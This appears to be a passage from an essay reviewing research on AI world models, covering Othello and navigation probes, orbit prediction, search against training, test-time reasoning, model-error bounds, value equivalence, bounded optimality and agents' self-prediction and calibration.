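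Network size doesn't explain the difference. The second and third networks are equally large, about 17 times the size of the first, yet the second did no better than the first. The third had three times as many training routes as the second, but the variety of its routes seems a more likely explanation for its success. Even the third network's map was poor. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that fitted its directions, they needed streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added errors at the same rate to correct directions, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

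Othello-GPT passed both of the same tests and played almost perfectly after forced changes of move. Another version, trained on about 110,000 tournament games, did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the testers forced a change. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a network that learns only from them sees a narrow part of the game, like a driver who only takes the shortest route. But this version was also trained on far fewer games.

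### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind what it predicts. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravity also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation its predictions explained) above 0.9999.

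They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network did poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

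The comparison favours that simple method, because a small planet's mass can't be worked out from its orbit. To make up for this, the researchers gave the network two known forces from each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the motion, and the network still didn't arrive at Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) largely overturns the pessimistic reading of these results. It reports that similar networks can learn Newton's model if their design favours smoothness in space and reliance on the recent past. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which ones were neighbours. The amount of past motion given to the network also determined which model it learned. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can predict by completing the curve, so it has less need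 to work out how the planet's motion is changing. The 2025 result is therefore evidence about one way of building and training a network, and does not establish a general limit on prediction.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining forces badly. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so this looks more like a failure to use a world model than a lack of one.

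### Two scores for many systems

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study allows a rough comparison of capability and coherence across eight language models. The models solved puzzles about how three people were seated. The researchers also checked whether each model allowed the same further clues after two sets of clues that meant the same thing, and whether it recognised the differences between sets that meant different things.

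| Model | Puzzles solved | Same meaning treated alike | Differences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 18% | 23% |
| Mixtral | 88% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 21% | 56% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 25% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 21% | 56% |

The correlations between the number of puzzles solved and the two other scores are about 0.5 and 0.6. The better solvers tended to be more coherent, but with only eight models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but still treated most pairs of equivalent clues differently.

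*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and AI models learn the rules of 43 small grid worlds. Players first explored a world with no goal, restarting whenever they liked. They then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or produce a given arrangement of objects. The first task mostly tests the player's world model, while the third also tests planning.

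People outscored all five AI models, which dated from mid-2025, in every world and on every kind of task. But the human score for each task was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each AI model had one attempt. Among the AI models, scores rose steadily with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds. Cost is a crude measure of capability, so this is again weak evidence that more capable AI systems tend to have better world models.

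People and the AI models also explored differently. Restarting and waiting made up about a quarter of the different actions people tried, but less than 7% for every AI model. Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the worlds. After restarting, people often repeated what they had just done, which is a good way to test a guess about the rules. The AI models also tended to keep a rule after seeing evidence against it. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the players built their world models. The measured size of the gap is probably out of date, because newer systems have done far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of Warrier and colleagues' test with these newer systems.

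*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) scores agents separately on a set of tasks and on a quiz they take afterwards about where things are, how places connect and what objects are like. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that success fell sharply as the tasks got harder, while quiz scores changed much less. It concludes that agents may complete tasks without understanding their world. The results suggest something closer to the opposite, that agents still knew the facts when they failed the hard tasks. They may have lacked knowledge that the quiz didn't cover, such as what a long series of actions would do.

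Recent systems still struggle to look far ahead. *World Agent* (2026) tests whether language models can keep a simulated world running. On one set of tasks, nine models had completion scores between 0.69 and 0.81, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest. But all the models tested scored below 0.25 on looking ahead, and none could reliably predict the state of the world 48 time units later. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at looking ahead, so the same model did not lead on both skills.

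A model can predict each step well and still score low on distant predictions. If it is right about each step 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will be right about 48 steps in a row only 38% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes the same pattern, in which near-perfect accuracy over one step collapses over many.

### Accurate about what?

Video generators can also serve as world models for robots, but a measure of picture quality can miss errors in what they predict. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) describes a clip in which a person is supposed to sit down while the camera is turned away. When the camera turns back, the picture is sharp and the room is right, but the person is still standing.

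*World-in-World* (2025) found that a generator that makes good pictures doesn't necessarily help an agent do its task, and that responding correctly to the agent's actions matters more. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 made the best-looking videos but improved little on measures specific to robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports a system that predicted touch better than a rival but never completed the task, while the rival succeeded 70% of the time. These results are evidence against a link between capability and picture quality, but much weaker evidence against a link between capability and predicting the effects of actions.

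### Real models, narrow rules or strict tests

One explanation for the failures is that the tests require more than the tasks did. As Zhu points out, a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and a network trained to predict legal moves doesn't have to distinguish them. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to reconstruct the board, and the reconstructions were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. Likewise, a network that always takes the shortest route needs little information about other streets.

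This explains why a network might never learn the rest of the map, but the gap still matters because any driver may meet a detour. Similarly, the theorem on general agents guarantees a model only when an agent succeeds at many different goals.

Vafa and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the networks rely on many narrow rules, each suited to a particular task. They cite other researchers who found collections of such rules in a network trained on Othello. The orbit network's changing formulas fit this explanation well, but Li and colleagues' results on impossible boards fit it less well, because rules that still give the right moves on boards that never occur do much of what a model of the game would do.

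What Othello networks learned also helped them with new tasks. In the 2025 study, a network that had first learned to predict moves then learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Yet when both networks learned arbitrary labels, the one first trained on moves was no better at giving the same answer for identical boards (0.70 against 0.71). It seems to have had usable information about the board but not to have relied on it for every new task.

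These results best fit the view that AI systems have real world models, but that these are reliable only over roughly the range of situations that training made important. If so, high scores on one kind of task are weak evidence of a good world model, and success across many kinds is stronger evidence. The leading systems of 2026, which train on far more varied tasks, should also treat equivalent clues more consistently than the eight language models of 2024, but there seems to be no published test of this.

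## How much of intelligence lies in the use of a model

A beginner who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly which position will follow any legal move. The world champion can't predict this any better, but will win every game between them. Since their models of how the board changes are equally accurate, the difference must lie in how they use them.

The rules of chess alone determine the best move against perfect play. The beginner could in principle find it without knowing how the opponent will reply, by following every line to the end of the game and then working backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. But this would take far more computation than anyone has. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four moves (counting each side's moves separately) and about 729 million ways to play the next six.

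Real players therefore depend on search and judgement. Search is choosing which lines to follow and how far. Judgement is estimating who is winning in the positions where the search stops. A beginner might look one move ahead and count the pieces. A champion dismisses most moves at a glance, follows the rest much further, and can see when a side is losing despite having an extra pawn.

### Search against training

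Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He used DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. It searches through possible moves using a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from a given position. The program is given the rules, so its model of the game is exact, and training improves only the network's suggestions and estimates.

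Jones found that ten times as much computation in training can make up for about a fifteenfold cut in search during play. If one player examines 1,500 positions before each move, another with ten times the training should play about as well by examining 100, and one with a hundred times the training by examining about seven. The trade-off can't continue much beyond that, because there is hardly any search left to cut.

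As players improve, each further gain also takes more training compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), each tenfold increase in training compute added the same number of Elo points in Jones's experiments, on both small and large boards. The third tenfold increase therefore adds as many points as the first but takes a hundred times as much compute. Other researchers found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

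### Longer reasoning with the same network

Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by leaving the network unchanged and letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers.

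How much extra reasoning helps depends on the problem and on how the model was trained. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that thinking for more than 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) brought no gain on two sets of routine mathematics problems. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores on harder problems kept rising for longer before flattening. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training a model with a fixed limit on its reasoning makes it better within that limit but reduces what it gains from more time.

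*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest case. If each block of reasoning has the same chance q of solving the problem, then:

Chance of success after K blocks = 1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose each block of time has the same independent chance, q, of success. When q is 0.1, the chance of succeeding at least once is 65% after ten blocks and 88% after twenty. When q is zero, more time doesn't help. But according to the paper, an unfinished attempt may already contain a good strategy, so the next block isn't a fresh start. The paper therefore separates finding a strategy from carrying it out.

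A higher token limit can help a model solve problems even though its longer answers are not more likely to be right. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept improving on hard problems as its limit rose to 32,000 tokens and beyond. But when only one of two attempts at the same hard problem was right, it was the shorter one 60% of the time, probably because the model keeps writing when it has not found the answer.

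More reasoning can also make a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. The models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, and the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests. Still, the models had all the information they needed to answer, and lost accuracy by computing the wrong things.

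ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The table gives the results with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes.

| Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
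| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The model scored more than three times as high at the maximum reasoning setting as at the low one, although a little reasoning was worse than none. The maximum setting also cost the least to run, perhaps because more reasoning led to fewer wasted moves. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize reports that when the harness also preserved the model's reasoning between moves, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% in much the same way.

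Not all of these gains come from better use of a model, because the player has to work out the rules as it goes. Some of its reasoning builds the world model, and a player that forgets its reasoning may have to rebuild it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at two earlier systems that scored below 0.5%. These systems often saw what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, mistook the game for another one, or completed a level without learning how the game worked. Searching further ahead with the wrong rules would not have helped them much. Hex is a cleaner test of how well a model is used, because the program has the right rules throughout.

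### What an error in the model can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a model's errors can distort an agent's estimate of how well a policy will do. The agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, counted in this way, and can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as:

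|true value − value in the model| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γε_T ÷ [2(1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward. The transition error, ε_T, is the largest sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. An ε_T of 0.02 means that the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, because each misplaced share counts once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

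With a discount γ of 0.9, a transition error of 0.02 and no error in the rewards, the limit is:

0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (2 × 0.1²) = 0.9

The highest possible value is 10, so the model's estimate can be wrong by at most 9% of the maximum.

Lobel and Parr prove that the lemma is too pessimistic. It allows the model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Correcting this gives:

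|true value − value in the model| ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ [1 − γ(1 − ε_T ÷ 2)]

For the same figures, the limit falls to 10 − 1/0.109, or about 0.83. This limit can't be lowered, because a simple example reaches it. A lamp that never fails gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays lit, but the agent's model assigns it a 1% chance of failing for good at each step. The lamp's true value is 10, while its value under the model is 9.17.

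An agent that plans perfectly with a false model picks whichever policy looks best in that model. At worst, it undervalues the best policy by 0.83 and overvalues the one it picks by the same amount, so it loses at most about 1.65 out of 10.

Accuracy matters more to an agent that looks further ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the lemma's limit on the error in the model's estimate grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and the transition error is still 0.02, the lemma's limit is 99 out of a maximum of 100. Lobel and Parr's limit is about 50, so even a 1% error at each step could make the agent misjudge a policy by half the maximum.

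However, these limits describe the worst case and depend only on the size of the largest error. An agent may lose nothing from a large error about something that doesn't affect its choice. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers can't expect better guarantees from further analysis of such limits, and that they should change what they train the model to get right.

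### Right about what affects the decision

Designers usually train a model to predict the next state, then plan with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that models that predicted better often didn't lead to better control on simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also altered a model so that it predicted about as well as before but controlled the cart much worse. One explanation is that a model's average accuracy covers many situations that never arise under good control.

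An example shows how a much less accurate model can lead to a better decision. A courier can ring the customer's doorbell or leave the parcel in a locker. If she rings, the customer may take the parcel, a neighbour may take it, or nobody may answer. Delivery to either person is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the locker is worth 0.78.

| | Customer | Neighbour | Nobody | Transition error | Value of ringing |
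|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | 0.80 |
| Crude model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Close model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The crude model is badly wrong about who will take the parcel, but it gives the right value, so the courier rings. The close model's transition error is only a tenth as large, but with that model she uses the locker and loses 0.02 on average.

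Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea exact in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, planning methods repeatedly calculate:

Σ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions a, and the inner sum over next states s′. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if replacing the true rewards and probabilities with the model's never changes the result. The crude model meets this condition for the courier's decision, but it would fail if she also had to tell the customer where to collect the parcel. Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions grows, and that only the true environment qualifies when the set includes all of them. This fits the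 theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent needs an accurate model because it has so many different goals.

DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Nature* in 2020, plans with a learned model that predicts the reward, the eventual result and the moves that its search will favour. The model doesn't have to be able to reconstruct the board. MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position, but not their effects. It still matched AlphaZero at chess. A beginner might therefore be better than MuZero at predicting where every piece will stand after five given moves, and still lose to it every time.

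This makes it hard to defend the claim that more accurate models make an agent more intelligent, unless "accurate" means accurate about what affects the agent's decisions. Zhu likewise notes that designers may fit a model for decision-making rather than for accuracy alone.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that puts use first in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They wanted to know how well an agent could do with the computer it actually has. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine:

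Best program for M = argmax V(program, M, E), over every program that M can run

V is the expected score of machine M when it runs a program in a set of environments E. If the machine takes too long to decide, its score falls, so the program has to balance better decisions against faster ones. Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal agent is possible by definition. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be best.

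On this view, an accurate model is worth using only if it helps more than other uses of the same computation would. For example, a chess computer might have time to judge 810,000 positions, enough to look four moves ahead if it considers every move. With a more accurate method of judgement that takes thirty times as long per position, it could look only three moves ahead. The better judgement may or may not make up for the lost move, and the answer could change on a faster machine.

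Finding the best program is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. On sufficiently hard problems, a program must do as well as the best one, but it may run on a machine that is faster than the best program's by some fixed factor. This lets engineers ignore small differences in speed, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms.

Bounded optimality is a good target for designers, but it doesn't rank agents by intelligence. A thermostat may run the best possible program for its tiny chip, while a huge computer runs a wasteful program that can do far more. The thermostat makes better use of its hardware, but few people would call it more intelligent. One could compare the two agents' scores instead, but the result would depend on the choice of environments, as it does with Legg and Hutter's measure.

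### Judgement as a model

A defender of the model view could reply that the chess champion does have a better model than the beginner. Her judgement that White has a 70% chance of winning is a prediction, which an observer can check by seeing whether White wins about seven in ten of the games she rates this way. AlphaZero's network learns to judge positions by predicting the winners of games the program has played against itself. So the beginner has an exact model of how the board changes but a poor model of who will win.

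This is a fair reply, but Jones's results show that players differ in more than judgement. A network with less training can play as well as one with more if it searches about fifteen times as much. If judgement counts as the model, the player with the worse model does equally well because it searches more.

The defender could then say that a player who has searched has a better estimate of who will win, and so a better model. But this would make planning part of the model and leave nothing for "use" to describe. Agent C from the parcel example has the right figures for both routes but never compares them. On this view, it lacks an accurate model of which route to take.

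A broad definition of a world model leads to the same result. Zhu includes any learned representation that captures something about the environment and helps with understanding, prediction or decision-making. He adds that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit world model. A policy predicts the next action from what has happened so far, and a model of the environment predicts the next observation, so a single network can learn both. This idea is useful for designing networks, but if every useful internal state counts as a model, then whenever one agent does better than another, some difference inside them will count as a better model. The claim that greater intelligence is the better use of better models then couldn't be false, and it wouldn't explain what makes an agent intelligent.

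To keep the claim testable, we need to separate models from judgement before looking at the results. One way is to count as a world model only the information that remains correct when the goal changes. Suppose a chess champion and her opponent agree that whoever gets checkmated wins. Both can still predict the position after any move, but the champion's sense of who is winning is now unreliable. She can't correct it by reversing it, because her opponent is trying to get checkmated too. She would probably still win, since she searches better and knows a lot about how kings get trapped. But by this test, most of her advantage in ordinary chess would count as better use of a model.

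The tester should also choose in advance which of the model's predictions to check, such as how often a neighbour takes the parcel, and check them separately from the agent's success. Otherwise, any model a successful agent had could count as "accurate about what affects decisions". For value equivalence, the tester would have to fix the set of policies and value functions first.

"Use" also needs a limit. If it covers everything an agent does apart from predicting, then any advantage must come from a better model or better use, and the full claim can't be false either. It seems reasonable to exclude habits that involve no predictions. The claim would then be false if some agent outperformed its rivals across many tasks because it had inherited good habits, without predicting, searching or judging any better than they did.

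Even with these limits, the share of intelligence that lies in using a model varies with the task. The beginner at chess would gain nothing from a more accurate model of how the pieces move, but an investor who follows Markowitz's method could gain a lot from better estimates of returns.

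## What an agent gains from modelling itself

An agent that knows which of its answers are likely to be wrong can stay silent when a mistake would be costly. Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 2 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for silence. If a player has a chance p of being right, her expected score from answering is:

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Her expected score from answering a question is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds. Suppose her chance is 0.9 on five of the ten questions and 0.5 on the other five. Each easy question adds 0.7 points to her score on average and each hard one subtracts 0.5, so she can expect 1.0 if she answers all ten. If she knows her chances, she skips the hard questions and can expect 3.5 with the same knowledge of the world.

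Partial self-knowledge may not help, depending on what is wrong with it.

| Player | Believed chance, easy | Believed chance, hard | Questions answered | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.5 | Easy five | 3.5 |
| Knows only her average | 0.7 | 0.7 | All ten | 1.0 |
| Slightly overconfident | 0.95 | 0.6 | Easy five | 3.5 |
| Very overconfident | 1.0 | 0.7 | All ten | 1.0 |
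| Very underconfident | 0.6 | 0.2 | None | 0 |

The player who knows only her average is perfectly calibrated, since she gives every question a 0.7 chance of being right and gets 70% of them right. But she can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones. The very overconfident player can, but gains nothing from it because all her estimates are above two-thirds. The very underconfident player would do better with no self-knowledge.

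An agent needs beliefs about itself to predict whether it can finish a task that it hasn't started. Two climbers may know a cliff equally well, though only one is strong enough to climb it. Confidence in an answer is arguably different, because it is a belief about the world. Someone who is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't need a separate belief about herself to know that she has a 90% chance of being right.

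*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates a language model's confidence in one response from its confidence in being able to answer the question, because the same model may respond differently each time. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. It might check one solution and be almost certain of it, but it needs the 60% figure to decide how many attempts to make. Three independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one right answer.

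### Predictions that an agent can't get right

An agent can't predict some facts about itself. Suppose a robot predicts which arm it will raise and then raises the other. Its prediction is always wrong, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the robot uses the prediction to decide what to do. Other self-predictions can help make themselves true, as when someone predicts that she will go for a run and goes partly because she said she would.

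The physicist David Wolpert extended this argument to any device that observes, predicts or remembers. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) used it against Laplace's claim that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) describes a device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and by its yes-or-no answer. Every device has some question that it can't be sure of answering correctly, such as "Will your answer to this question be no?" Adding a second device to answer that question doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with such a question of its own.

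Wolpert also proves a result about pairs of agents. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and at the same time asks Alice whether Bob is answering no.

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Exactly one of Alice and Bob is right in every case. This is Hibbard's guessing game again, with Bob as the predictor and Alice as the evader. Wolpert proves that two devices can't both be certain to predict each other, however much computing power they have, if the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. One may still be able to predict the other.

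These results show only that an agent can't be guaranteed to answer every question about itself or an equal. Bob and Alice could still predict each other's lunch orders almost perfectly. An agent can also be right about the probabilities when it can't be sure of the answer. If Bob and Alice each decide by tossing a coin, each can correctly give the other a 50% chance of saying yes.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

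AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but its own policy is not part of the world it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't expect anything in it to change how she thinks. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment, so a power cut or a rival could change how it works.

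AIXI can't simply add itself to its list of possible worlds. The list contains only environments that a program can simulate, at least approximately, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not on the list, and AIXI may never learn to predict it.

An agent that updates probabilities will learn to predict the other players if it starts by giving some probability to what they do. But if the others choose their best replies to what they expect of it, the strategies it considers possible must include those best replies too. Game theorists call finding such a set of strategies the grain of truth problem.

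*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' expectations can be correct. If each player also thinks the other might play tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider possible. Adding it would change what the players expect, which could change the best reply again.

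A more direct repair is for AIXI to predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can go wrong even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions that no program could generate, the predictor never comes to reliably assign a high probability to the next observation matching the action. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments.

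### Reflective oracles

Agents can't always predict each other by simulation. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that if two programs simulate each other, neither may ever finish. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs without simulating them. A program can query it about whether another program, or the program itself, will output 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

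That last rule lets the oracle handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose the program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.5, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, which would make q equal to 1.
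- If q is above 0.5, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 0.5, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle still can't predict which digit the program will output, so this doesn't contradict Wolpert. But the oracle does give the agents probabilities that stay correct even when the programs consult it about themselves.

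Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of policies that includes every policy a program could follow and the best replies of agents that are uncertain which of these policies other agents follow. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle can therefore reason about other agents as powerful as itself. An ordinary program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely, but it can never determine how close its approximation is.

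Even with the oracle, an agent may explore too little to learn the truth, like the AIXI that keeps sitting still. Leike and colleagues therefore use agents that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and act on it for a while. They prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

Wyeth and Hutter, with colleagues including Leike and Taylor, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully solve the original problem, in which the players already know the rules of the game, and they supply the missing proof. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but note that its agents have unlimited computing power. It therefore doesn't show how a real agent should reason about improving its own limited abilities.

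### Predicting one's own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts the agent inside the world it models. Its hypotheses are whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's predictions then have two parts:

Self-model: ρ(next action | history)

Environment model: ρ(next observation | history, next action)

Here ρ is the agent's mixture of all the universes it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The agent updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as each observation.

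A self-model can reduce how much planning an agent needs. A chess player can judge a move by predicting how she would play on from there, without searching for the best way to continue. Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and its self-model learns to predict the resulting choices. If the agent then uses its self-model to judge what follows those three steps, it is in effect planning six steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict these new choices, the agent is in effect planning nine steps ahead, and so on. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, uses the same idea with a separate self-model. Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's perfect planning if its self-model comes to predict the agent's choices correctly, and Wyeth and colleagues show how to construct such a self-model.

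A self-model can also help an agent predict others that resemble it. Suppose two players play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player thinks there is a 90% chance that the other is an exact copy, which will make the same choice, and a 10% chance that it is a stranger who will choose by tossing a coin.

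| Choice | Chance that the other cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.95 | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 |
| Defect | 0.05 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 |

On these figures, the player should cooperate, as it should whenever the chance of facing a copy is above 43%. But this treats the player's choice as evidence of what the copy will do, which philosophers dispute. On the orthodox view, the player should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything and defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. Two copies that reason this way get 1 each, whereas two that treat their choices as evidence get 3 each. However, a player that mistakes a defector for a copy will cooperate and get 0, so the benefit depends on knowing how similar the other agent is.

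### Language models' knowledge of their own answers

Researchers have tested whether language models can estimate how likely their answers are to be right. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to choose one of four answers and state the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

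Each model's score is its Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

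The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. One way to allow for this is to compare each player's score with the score it would have got by stating its overall success rate every time.

| Player | Right answers | Score from stating its average | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 |

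The volunteer's score was about 50% lower than it would have been with only an average, while Gemini's was about 28% lower. On this comparison, the volunteer seems to have had better self-knowledge, though one person's results are weak evidence about people in general.

### Predicting success before trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, whether they would succeed. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

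In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts for such tasks, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. Each model saw 512 sequences of nine contracts and learned the result of each contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn $4.50 per sequence.

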